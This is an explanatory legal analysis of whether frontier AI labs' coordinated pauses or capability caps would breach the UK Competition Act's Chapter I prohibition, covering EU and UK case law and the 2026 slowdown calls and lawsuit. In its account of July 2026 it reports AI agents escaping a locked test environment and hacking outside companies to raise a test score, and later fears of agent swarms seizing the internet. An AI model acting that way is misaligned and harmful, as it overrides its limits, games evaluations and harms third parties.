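# AI development pauses and capability caps under the UK Chapter I prohibition

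## What the Chapter I prohibition forbids

The Chapter I prohibition, set out in section 2 of the Competition Act 1998, is the United Kingdom's ban on agreements between businesses that restrict competition. It covers every industry, subject to some exclusions. Its best-known targets are price-fixing cartels, but it also covers agreements about how much rival firms produce and how fast they improve their products, which makes it relevant to artificial intelligence. In 2026 leading AI developers said that work on the most capable models should slow down, and some of them want to slow down together. They might agree to stop some training or release for a time or until a condition is met (a coordinated pause), or not to build or release models above a set level of ability or training compute (a capability cap). Either would be a promise between competitors to limit what they develop or release.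 No UK court or regulator appears to have ruled on such a promise, so whether the prohibition forbids it has to be worked out from the wording of the Act and from cases about other markets.

### The elements of section 2

Section 2(1) prohibits agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings, and concerted practices, if their object or effect is to prevent, restrict or distort competition within the UK. The prohibition applies only if the agreement also has a link to UK trade and does not qualify for an exemption.

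The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main competition regulator, defines "undertaking" broadly in its *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023) as any person or body engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal status and however it is financed. A non-profit organisation that sells access to a model would therefore count. But a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary are a single undertaking, so a developer that orders such a subsidiary to stop a training run has not made an agreement between undertakings.

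An agreement exists when two or more undertakings have expressed what the CMA calls "a concurrence of wills" to cooperate. The prohibition also covers concerted practices, which can involve looser coordination, and decisions by trade bodies, which can include adopting a cap for their members. The CMA's guidance deals with agreements between competitors, including potential competitors. A firm is a potential competitor if it has real and concrete possibilities of entering the market, and nobody has to show that it would certainly have entered.

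The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 widened the required link to UK trade by replacing section 2(1) with effect from 1 January 2025. If the parties implement an agreement in the UK, or intend to, it is still enough that the agreement may affect trade there. The prohibition can now also cover agreements implemented elsewhere, if they are likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect" on trade within the UK. The CMA's 2023 guidance describes the older, narrower rule, so the Act is the better source on this point.

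The examples in section 2(2) include, at paragraph (b), agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment". A pause on release limits production in the ordinary sense, and a cap on training compute limits technical development and probably investment too. Section 18, which bans abuse of a dominant position, has a similar example but adds that the limit must be "to the prejudice of consumers", words that section 2(2)(b) does not contain.

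The examples show what kinds of agreement the prohibition can catch, but they aren't enough to show that a pause is unlawful. An agreement must also have the object or effect of restricting competition, and most of the argument in decided cases is about whether it does.

Section 2 is also subject to section 3, which lets ministers exclude whole classes of agreement. Ministers have used the Act's exclusion powers in emergencies, making public policy orders that lifted the prohibition for certain agreements on groceries and on Solent ferry crossings in March 2020, on dairy produce that May, and on carbon dioxide supplies in November 2021. The annotations to section 2, current to 2 August 2026, list no such order for AI.

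### Restriction by object

"Object" and "effect" are alternatives. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by its nature that no one has to prove its effect on the market. An agreement is a restriction by effect if a comparison of the market with and without it shows that it harms competition. The classification determines how much evidence a regulator needs, and it often determines the outcome of the case.

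The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, set out the modern test for object in *Groupement des cartes bancaires v Commission* (2014), known as *Cartes Bancaires*. Its case law matters here because section 2 follows the EU's ban on restrictive agreements, now Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

The dispute was about bank cards in France. Banks in a card system issue cards to customers and sign up the shops that accept them. The group running the system introduced three pricing measures, one of which charged banks that issued many cards but signed up few shops. The group said these banks were free-riding on other members' efforts to recruit shops. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, saw the measures as a way to hold back new entrants, who found shops hard to recruit and so had to pay the charge or issue fewer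 cards. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, agreed that the measures restricted competition by object.

The Court of Justice set that judgment aside. The General Court had thought it sufficient that the measures had the potential to harm competition, but the Court of Justice said the essential question is whether the coordination "reveals in itself a sufficient degree of harm to competition". To answer it, a court must consider the agreement's provisions, its objectives, and its economic and legal context, including the nature of the goods or services and the real conditions in the market. A court may also consider the parties' intentions, but it does not have to.

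The formula pushed each bank towards a certain ratio between issuing cards and signing up shops. At most, this made banks that benefited from others' recruiting contribute to its cost. The context supported this reading, because shops won't join a card system without cardholders, and customers don't want a card that few shops take. The Court accepted that the charges might still hinder new entrants or even drive them out, but it treated that as a question about effects.

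*Groupement des Cartes Bancaires (referral to the General Court)* (Canapa, 2016) reports that the General Court reconsidered the case and upheld the Commission's decision against the banks because the measures restricted competition by effect. An AI developer that defeats an argument about restriction by object would still have to answer one about restriction by effect.

The General Court had refused to read the category of restrictions by object narrowly, reasoning that the treaty's list of forbidden agreements is only illustrative. The Court of Justice called this an error. An authority that finds a restriction by object does not have to prove actual effects. If the category covered any agreement that looked worrying, authorities could skip that proof for agreements nobody had shown to be harmful by nature. Price-fixing between competitors belongs in the category because experience shows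 that it reduces output, raises prices and harms consumers.

A legitimate aim does not by itself prevent an agreement from being a restriction by object. In *Cartes Bancaires* (2014), the Court of Justice said that fighting free-riding was a legitimate aim, but that the measures could still have a restrictive object if one was established. In *Budapest Bank* (2020), it put the point more carefully, saying that an agreement with a legitimate aim can still restrict by object where it also pursues another, illegitimate aim, judged together with the agreement's content and context. That wording leaves some room for a developer whose only aim is safety, but it does not settle how a court should treat an agreement that pursues safety by limiting output.

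### What experience adds

*Budapest Bank* is the more useful of the two judgments for a new kind of agreement. From 1996 to 2008, banks in Hungary agreed to charge uniform interchange fees, which a shop's bank pays to the customer's bank on each card transaction. The fees were the same for Visa and MasterCard. Hungary's competition authority found that the agreement restricted competition both by object and by effect, and the country's supreme court asked the Court of Justice whether the object finding could stand.

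The authority had a reasonable argument from the treaty text, which lists agreements that "indirectly" fix prices, because interchange fees contribute to what shops pay. The Court agreed that such an agreement might fall within those words but did not treat the point as settled. It held that an agreement can be found to restrict competition by object, without any analysis of its effects, only if there is "sufficiently reliable and robust experience" that it is harmful by its very nature. The earlier decisions and judgments before the Court instead showed a need to examine the effects of interchange fees in depth. The Court left the final classification to the Hungarian court.

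The judgment also allowed courts to consider the counterfactual, meaning what would probably have happened without the agreement, when deciding whether an agreement restricts competition by object. One argument was that competition between card schemes pushes interchange fees up, because issuing banks want the revenue and shops have little power to resist. If there were strong indications that this was true, or even if the evidence was mixed, the Hungarian court could not ignore it when deciding on object. *Case C-228/18, Budapest Bank* (2020), a commentary on the specialist competition law blog Chillin'Competition, singles out this passage as probably the most relevant in the judgment.

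Practitioners drew slightly different lessons. The law firm Bristows, in *More objects and effects under Article 101*, describes first asking whether experience shows that this category of agreement is harmful by nature and, if it does, checking that answer against the economic and legal context. Allen & Overy's *ECJ tightens preconditions for finding by object antitrust law infringements* suggests that the Court was more demanding about experience here probably because the conduct was atypical. If that is right, it helps anyone defending an AI pause, which is also highly atypical.

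But how much relevant experience there is depends on how the agreement is described. There is no experience of AI developers agreeing to delay models they consider dangerous, but a great deal of competitors agreeing to produce less. The CMA lists agreements to limit output or sales among the types that authorities and courts have found restrictive by object, along with paying a competitor to delay launching a competing product. The list does not name agreements to slow technical development, though the CMA offers it only as a set of examples. Neither *Cartes Bancaires* nor *Budapest Bank* establishes how general the description should be. In *Budapest Bank* the Court asked about experience with agreements on interchange fees rather than price-fixing in general, which favours the more specific description. This is an inference from the Court's reasoning, and a UK judge could fairly resist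 it where the content of an agreement is a plain promise to withhold products.

### Effects that are large enough to count

If an agreement does not restrict competition by object, its effects on competition must be shown. The Court of Justice requires a comparison with competition as it would have been without the agreement, using factors such as the price, quantity and quality of goods or services. The CMA adds that weaker competition may also harm innovation and product variety.

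The harm must also be appreciable, meaning more than trivial. The word "appreciable" comes from the case law, not section 2(1), and the CMA applies the requirement to restrictions by object and by effect. But in *Expedia* (2012) the Court of Justice held that an agreement with an anticompetitive object that may affect trade between EU member states is an appreciable restriction by its nature, whatever the parties' market shares. In an effects case, the size of the parties and the reach of the restriction matter much more. A three-week delay agreed by two small developers might not be appreciable, but it is hard to see how that could be true of a long pause agreed by most frontier companies.

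### The order of questions, and who must prove what

A court or the CMA can take the questions in this order:

1. **Agreement.** Is there an agreement, concerted practice or association decision between undertakings, with the required link to UK trade? The CMA must prove this, or the claimant in a private action. If the answer is no, the prohibition does not apply.
2. **Object.** Do the content, aims and context reveal a sufficient degree of harm? The same side carries the burden. If it succeeds, it can skip the next question.
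3. **Effect.** Compared with the counterfactual, does the agreement appreciably restrict competition? Again the CMA or the claimant must prove it, and if they cannot, the agreement is lawful under Chapter I.
4. **Exemption.** Do the benefits of the agreement satisfy the four conditions in section 9? Here the burden moves. Section 9(2) puts it on the party claiming the exemption.

Under *Budapest Bank*, an authority may argue that an agreement restricts competition both by object and by effect, but it must support each finding with evidence and specify which finding each piece of evidence supports.

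The burden of proof for a safety argument depends on the stage at which a developer raises it. At the object stage, the developer can point to safety as part of the agreement's aims and context, while the CMA still has to establish the restriction. Under section 9, the developer has to prove that the agreement qualifies for exemption, with evidence of its benefits.

Developers also can no longer use the old procedure to get formal clearance in advance. Until May 2004, a company could notify an agreement to the Office of Fair Trading, then the regulator, and ask for guidance or a decision. Notification also protected the company from fines while the regulator considered the agreement. Parliament has since ended that system. An agreement that meets the section 9 conditions is now exempt automatically, but the parties have to assess for themselves whether it does, and they find out only afterwards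 if they were wrong.

### Which European judgments count in a UK court

*Cartes Bancaires* and *Budapest Bank* are EU judgments. Now that the UK has left the EU, section 60A of the Act governs their standing. The section took effect on 31 December 2020, and the version of the Act current to 2 August 2026 shows no amendments to it.

UK courts, tribunals and the CMA must act with a view to avoiding inconsistency with the principles and decisions of the European Court from before the end of the Brexit transition period on that same date. Both card judgments were made before then, *Budapest Bank* by about nine months. For European Commission decisions and statements from the same period, UK decision-makers need only "have regard" to them, which means they must consider them but don't have to follow them.

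There are ways out. The duty gives way where a binding UK judgment requires a different result. A court may also depart from an older EU ruling if it thinks that appropriate in the light of one or more listed factors. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2020* (2021) describes this as a power to depart from both treaty principles and earlier case law. The factors include:

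- differences between UK and EU markets,
- generally accepted principles of competition analysis,
- developments in forms of economic activity since the ruling,
- the particular circumstances of the case.

Someone will surely cite the third of these in a case about AI. A developer could argue that judges who decided cases on card fees and farm products were not thinking about anything like frontier models. The CMA could use the same words to argue for a stricter approach, and section 60A does not favour either side.

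Section 60A does not require UK courts to follow EU rulings made after 2020, and courts must disregard those rulings when working out what the older EU principles were. A later ruling is still one of the listed reasons why a UK court may, but need not, depart from an earlier one. UK courts can no longer refer questions of EU law to the EU Court of Justice.

The CMA's guidance shows how the regulator is likely to read the Act, but it is not law in the sense that the Act and the case law are, and the CMA issues it without prejudice to the case law. EU law also applies where an agreement affects trade within the EU. A pause among companies that sell worldwide would have to satisfy Article 101 separately, as the Court of Justice currently interprets it.

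### Consequences of an infringement

A prohibited agreement is void under section 2(4), so a developer that kept to a prohibited pause agreement could not enforce it in court against one that broke it. If only some clauses infringe and a court can separate them from the rest, the remaining clauses may still be valid.

The CMA can also fine each undertaking that infringed the prohibition intentionally or negligently. In setting the amount, the CMA must consider the seriousness of the infringement and the need to deter others. Section 36 caps the fine at 10% of the undertaking's turnover, calculated under a ministerial order that counts worldwide turnover. For a large technology group with a small AI division, the cap therefore depends on the whole group's sales.

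While it is still investigating, the regulator can give urgent directions to prevent significant damage to particular people or to protect the public interest, unless a party produces evidence that the agreement would probably qualify for exemption. Breaking a direction without a reasonable excuse can lead to a further penalty. For an undertaking, the maximum is 5% of turnover as a fixed sum, or 5% of daily turnover for each day the breach lasts.

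People who suffer loss may claim damages in the ordinary courts or in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, the specialist court for such cases. Once the CMA's infringement decision becomes final, it binds the court hearing the claim, so claimants need to prove only their loss and that the infringement caused it. The Tribunal can also authorise one representative to claim for a whole class, including UK residents who neither signed up nor opted out.

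## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI, and whether they form an agreement

Those consequences can follow only if two or more developers have made an agreement or coordinated in some looser way. Between June and September 2026, the leaders of four frontier labs (companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability) publicly supported slowing AI development. Customers in the United States have already sued, alleging an illegal agreement. A UK court would first have to decide whether the labs had agreed or coordinated, or whether their leaders simply held the same opinion.

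### From June to September

On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development. It was the first frontier lab to do so explicitly, according to the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The call did not in itself commit Anthropic to using such a mechanism. The company also disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

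On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy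 Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so at least one company, and not only its staff, contributed to the statement. The signatories also said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each loses by cooperating alone. Members of an ordinary cartel are in the same position, since each would like less competition but would lose by being the only one to stop competing. The labs answer that the public would benefit from their restraint too, which matters later in the legal analysis but does not affect whether they have coordinated.

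Amodei then published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The following Tuesday, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had been engaging with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, which means the contact began before the essay appeared. He said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, and compared the work to cooperation between airlines (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

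### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and in the OpenAI breach a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He set out three steps. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever the others did. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones.

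Only the second step looks like a possible agreement between competitors. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but an agreement can limit technical development, in the words of section 2(2)(b), without halting it. His outline of the second step gave no figure for the rate and no start date.

He also wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He thought it would help if the US government mediated discussions between labs or at least enabled them, and said that to do so it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

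A competition authority would be most interested in Amodei's argument in the essay that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that careful companies should not lose out to careless ones. But the authority could read the same words as describing what each party gains from a cartel, which is the assurance that no rival will take its customers while it holds back.

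By November, Amodei was concentrating on legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for a law, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and described Anthropic's first steps as voluntary and unilateral. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still wanted it to go more slowly. If a legislature sets the limit and each company obeys it, the companies don't need to agree on anything.

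On 29 September six AI companies joined President Trump in signing a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A voluntary accord can be an agreement under Chapter I because the parties need not intend it to be legally binding, but neither account mentions a limit on the pace of AI development.

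### The *Buist* lawsuit

Six days after the September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paid subscribers to those services in the United States. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they allege an agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements. They are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

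The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their facts all come from named executives' public statements and press reports. They have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

The plaintiffs rely heavily on the request for a waiver. Amodei wrote that certain conversations would need one, Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait, and the next day Lehane confirmed that contact had already begun. The plaintiffs say this shows that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway.

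A company's request for permission to do something does not clearly show that it has already done it. Altman's full remark was that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence", and he made it while welcoming a federal framework of consistent safety requirements. Lehane also talked about coordination on safety. Neither promised to delay training or releasing anything.

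The plaintiffs argue that subscribers will get less for their money if the leading rivals agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". This theory of harm does not require a price increase. The plaintiffs object to private agreement between the companies. According to Stan, they do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and the Associated Press reported that they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

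The court does not appear to have ruled on the claim by early December 2026, so all of this remains allegation. The plaintiffs' first obstacle will probably be *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which the US Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and that parallel conduct alone is not enough. A US ruling would not bind a UK court, but evidence that comes out in the case could help a UK claimant.

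### Reactions to an antitrust exemption

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was the first US competition official to react publicly. He said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors and protect the leading companies. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The administration seems to have taken a similar view, judging by the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

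Some members of Congress were more receptive. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Claims Journal wrote in mid-September that any such proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year. An exemption for sharing information about threats would not obviously cover an agreement to develop more slowly.

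Outside government, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse but still proposed a way to structure safety talks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf's point about incentives is fair, because a leader has more to gain than a challenger from an agreement that holds everyone to the same pace, even if the leader's fears are sincere.

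In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts considered whether agreements to slow the rollout of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the competition agencies would help. One contributor objected to weighing safety against lost competition at all, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, was more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

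In the UK, the CMA does not appear to have made any public statement about a slowdown.

### When public statements become a concerted practice

The *Buist* plaintiffs have to show an agreement, but under Chapter I a concerted practice is enough. The Court of Justice has defined that term broadly. In *Dyestuffs* (1972) it described coordination between companies that "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". In *Suiker Unie* (1975) it held that a company may adapt intelligently to its competitors' existing and expected conduct, but may not have direct or indirect contact with them that has the object or effect of influencing their conduct or revealing what the company itself has decided or intends to do.

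A claimant must also show that the companies acted on the contact in the market. But the court presumes that a company which stays in the market takes account of what it learned from its competitors, unless the company proves otherwise. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), a case about mobile operators who had discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers, the Court of Justice held that this presumption can apply after a single meeting.

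The leading case on whether a company can make this kind of contact by publishing something is *Wood Pulp* (1993). Pulp producers, most of them outside the European Community, announced their prices to customers before each quarter, and the trade press quickly reported them. The prices were often the same and the announcements came close together. The European Commission inferred that the producers were colluding, but the Court of Justice annulled its main findings.

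The Court gave two relevant reasons. First, the announcements did not in themselves reduce each producer's uncertainty about its rivals, because a producer making one could not be sure what the others would do next. Second, parallel conduct proves coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation, and the Court's experts had found others. Buyers wanted to know prices in advance, and the market was transparent enough for producers to follow one another without any secret arrangement.

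Section 60A applies to both *Wood Pulp* and the two card judgments. *Wood Pulp* helps the labs a good deal because their statements were public and AI developers had an obvious common reason to worry that summer.

The Commission took a stricter view in its container shipping case, which ended in 2016. Fourteen shipping lines had been announcing planned price increases several weeks ahead on their websites and in the press, usually as an amount per container. The announcements did not give customers the full new price and did not bind the carriers. The Commission was concerned that the announcements were of little use to customers but let each carrier test whether its rivals would follow, without much risk of losing business. The carriers promised to announce figures that customers could rely on, no more than 31 days before they took effect.

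Because the Commission accepted the carriers' promises, it never decided whether they had broken the law, so its decision carries less weight in a UK court than *Wood Pulp* does. The decision is useful mainly for the practical question behind it, which is who can use the information. A customer can act on next month's shipping price. A chatbot subscriber can do little with the news that the chatbot's maker would like the whole industry to slow down, but a rival lab can act on it.

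The shipping lines, however, each announced their own plans, with an amount and a date. Amodei promised to admit evaluators, but otherwise mostly described what he wanted the industry and governments to do. A rival who read the essay would learn that Anthropic favoured a slowdown, but not when it would train its next model or how large that model would be.

The replies increase the legal risk. In guidelines published in 2011, which it has since replaced, the Commission said that a genuinely public announcement by one company is generally not a concerted practice. It added that the answer could change if competitors responded with announcements of their own, because the companies might be using the exchange to reach a common understanding. Three rivals replied on the same day, which fits that pattern. However, the reported replies give no detail about what each company would do.

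A conditional promise would be much riskier legally. Suppose one lab announced that it would delay its next training run by three months if two named rivals did the same, and both said yes. That would probably be an agreement, even if the whole exchange took place on social media. Without a clear yes, it could still be a concerted practice. In *Cimenteries* (2000), a case about cement producers, the EU's General Court held that there is enough mutual contact for a concerted practice if one competitor discloses its intentions and another requests the disclosure "or, at the very least, accepts it". An offer that every rival ignores or rejects should not be enough.

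The condition has to depend on what competitors do. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise is also conditional, but it depends on Anthropic's own belief, so a rival can't infer from it what Anthropic would do in return if the rival slowed down.

### Private talks and go-betweens

Lehane's remark about several weeks of contact matters more under UK law than the essay does. The content of the three companies' discussions is not public. Comparing ways to contain a dangerous model would not by itself reduce competition over release dates. But if each company told the others when it planned to start its next big training run, that could be a concerted practice even if none promised to delay, because each would know something it would normally have to guess.

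The companies would not have to talk to each other directly. In 2006 the Court of Appeal decided two cases about indirect contact, one involving the toy retailers Argos and Littlewoods and the other replica football shirts. It held that retailers could take part in a concerted practice through a shared supplier. The test, adapted to AI, runs like this:

- Lab A tells a third party about its future plans, and a court can infer that A intends the third party to pass them on to influence the market.
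- The third party passes them to Lab C, which a court can take to know why A disclosed them.
- Lab C uses the information in deciding what to do.

This test bears on the first of Amodei's three steps, even though Anthropic adopted that step unilaterally. The same evaluators could end up working inside several labs, where they would see unreleased models and training plans. Checking each lab against its own commitments raises no problem under the test. A problem would arise if an evaluator told one lab that another had postponed a training run, and both labs understood that the evaluator was there to pass on such information. Separate teams for each lab and rules against sharing commercial plans would reduce the risk. A government official mediating between the labs could create the same problem by passing plans from one to another.

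The CMA can investigate under section 25 of the Competition Act once it has reasonable grounds for suspecting an infringement, and it can then demand documents. That threshold is well below what it would need for a finding against the companies, though it is debatable whether a remark about "safety" at a press briefing would meet it.

### The case that these were independent opinions

The labs' best defence is that they saw the same evidence and independently reached the same conclusion. In July, a serious breach at OpenAI gave all of them a new reason to worry, and Amodei wrote that similar, less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. More than 1,200 of the labs' staff had just signed a statement about pacing. Under *Wood Pulp*, a plausible innocent explanation defeats an inference of coordination that rests only on parallel behaviour.

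They also addressed much of what they said to governments. The July signatories asked for US support, and Amodei asked for a waiver and later for legislation. Asking for a law that would restrict competition is different from agreeing to restrict it, and even the *Buist* plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask for one. The supposed agreement also had no rate, start date or list of covered models, so it is hard to see how anyone could have told whether a lab had broken it.

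Copying a rival's safety practices is not necessarily collusion either. Amodei describes telling new recruits to explain to the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join, so that those companies would feel pressure to improve. Rivals that respond to that pressure are competing for staff, and *Suiker Unie* allows them to respond in this way.

A judge might reasonably find this defence convincing for the public statements. It would be much weaker if the labs actually slowed down at the same time. They have said that competitive pressure stops any one of them from slowing alone. If several then slowed together, each would have to explain why it had acted against what it had described as its own commercial interest, and an obvious explanation is that it knew in advance the others would do the same. A lab that paused after its own security breach,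 as OpenAI did in July, has a separate explanation, but a group of labs that delayed similar models for similar periods after weeks of private talks might have no such explanation.

On the public record, the events of 2026 look more like a proposal with prominent supporters than an agreement or concerted practice. This is an inference from European and UK case law, and what was said in the private talks could change it.

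### When Chapter I reaches labs abroad

Most of the companies involved are headquartered in the United States, although Google DeepMind is based in London. Chapter I can apply to a company without a UK office, and there are now two ways to show the required link to UK trade.

The older way is to show that the parties implemented the agreement in the UK, or intended to. In its 1988 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the Court of Justice held that foreign producers had implemented their alleged price agreement in the Community by selling there at the coordinated prices, whether or not they used local subsidiaries or agents. By the same reasoning, labs that agreed in San Francisco on a price for UK subscriptions would implement that agreement in the UK.

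The test of whether an agreement is implemented in the UK is harder to apply to a pause than to an agreement on sales terms, because the parties carry out a pause by not doing something. If two labs in California agree to leave a data centre in Texas idle, it is not clear that they have implemented anything in the UK. An agreement to withhold a finished model from UK customers has a closer connection to the UK, but a lab could still argue that not selling is different from selling on agreed terms.

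The 2024 amendment largely avoids that argument, because a likely "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect" on UK trade is now enough. In *Intel* (2017) the Court of Justice accepted a similar test under EU law, and held that an effect need only be probable to be foreseeable. A joint delay by most frontier labs would foreseeably affect the many UK businesses that use their models, and the effect would be hard to call insubstantial.

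Whether the effect is "immediate" is more open to argument. If the labs hold back a finished model, UK customers go without it straight away. If they agree to slow early research, customers may notice nothing for a year or more, and the labs could argue that too much happens in between for the effect to be immediate. A court might answer that the agreement changes competition from the day it starts, even if customers notice later. No UK judgment appears to have settled this question for an agreement about research.

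Congress can exempt companies from US antitrust law, but the Competition Act would still apply to an agreement with the required link to the UK. Schedule 3 of the Act excludes agreements that companies make to comply with a legal requirement. A US waiver would not qualify, because the requirement has to come from law in force in the UK and because a waiver only gives permission. For the same protection in the UK, the labs would need UK legislation or an exclusion order from ministers.

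## Irish beef processors: an agreed cut in capacity with a public purpose

If frontier labs agreed to slow down together, they would say that they were doing it for the public good, and a government might have encouraged them. Ten Irish beef processors made a similar argument for their 2002 plan to cut their industry's capacity by about a quarter. The plan followed a study that the Irish Government had helped to commission, and the processors told the competition regulator about the plan within weeks. In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that an agreement of this kind restricts competition by object. The judgment predates the end of the Brexit transition period, so section 60A applies to it as it does to the bank card cases.

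### The overcapacity and the plan

Beef processors buy cattle from farmers, slaughter and debone them, and sell the meat. Ireland had too many plants for the number of cattle. Trstenjak (2008), the advocate general who advised the Court's judges before they decided the case, gave two main reasons in *Opinion of Advocate General Trstenjak*. Processors had received heavy support to build and upgrade plants, regardless of demand for beef. They had also needed capacity for large seasonal peaks, which shrank once farmers spread cattle production over the year. By the time of the case, capacity exceeded the number of cattle by around 32% even at the busiest times. Farmers Weekly's *Irish meat processing industry faces cuts* reported that some factories were working a three-day week.

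In 1998 the consultancy McKinsey, working for both the government and the industry, recommended reducing the number of processors from 20 to between four and six. The companies that stayed would compensate those that left. McKinsey estimated that this would save the industry 18 million Irish pounds, and that related efficiency measures could save another 14 million. A task force set up by the agriculture minister reached similar conclusions in 1999 and called on the processors to create a compensation fund.

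The ten main processors, with about 93% of the market between them, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) in May 2002. They planned to remove enough capacity to process 420,000 cattle a year, or about 25% of the total. Some members, the "goers", would leave the industry, and the "stayers" would pay them to do so. Each goer would promise to:

- decommission its plants,
- sell its equipment only to buyers outside the island of Ireland, or to stayers as spare parts or back-up,
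- keep beef processing off the land for five years,
- stay out of cattle processing anywhere on the island for two years.

A goer had to leave altogether. It could not close an inefficient plant and keep a better one running.

The stayers would lend BIDS the money for the compensation, and a levy on slaughtered cattle would repay the loans. Each stayer would pay €2 a head up to its usual share of the industry's kill, which BIDS worked out from the previous three years, and €11 a head above that. A stayer whose usual share came to 100,000 cattle would pay €200,000 for processing that many, and another €110,000 if it processed 10,000 more. The stayers would otherwise remain free to set their own prices and output, and even to add capacity.

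### The rescue argument in court

The Irish regulator, then called the Competition Authority, objected to the plan in June 2003 and went to court. The first ruling, the High Court of Ireland's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd and Another* (2006), went against it. Mr Justice McKechnie noted that the arrangements did not fix prices or share out customers. He found too little evidence that the cut would cause a shortage of capacity, or that the levy would significantly raise prices or reduce output. He considered the industry largely "in survival mode", according to The Irish Times' *Competition Authority loses beef processors' challenge*.

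The Authority appealed, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the European Court whether the agreement restricted competition by object. BIDS argued that its members wanted to make the industry more competitive by removing some excess capacity. It said the stayers could meet all demand, so total output would not fall. They also had little power over prices, because up to 90% of demand came from outside Ireland and four large retailers dominated purchases at home.

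The European Court of Justice held that even if the processors had no subjective intention of restricting competition and only wanted to deal with a crisis in their industry, this was "irrelevant" to whether the prohibition applied. An agreement can have a restrictive object even if it also pursues legitimate aims. The processors could rely on their reasons, "if appropriate", only when claiming an exemption under what was then Article 81(3) of the EC Treaty. The UK equivalent is section 9.

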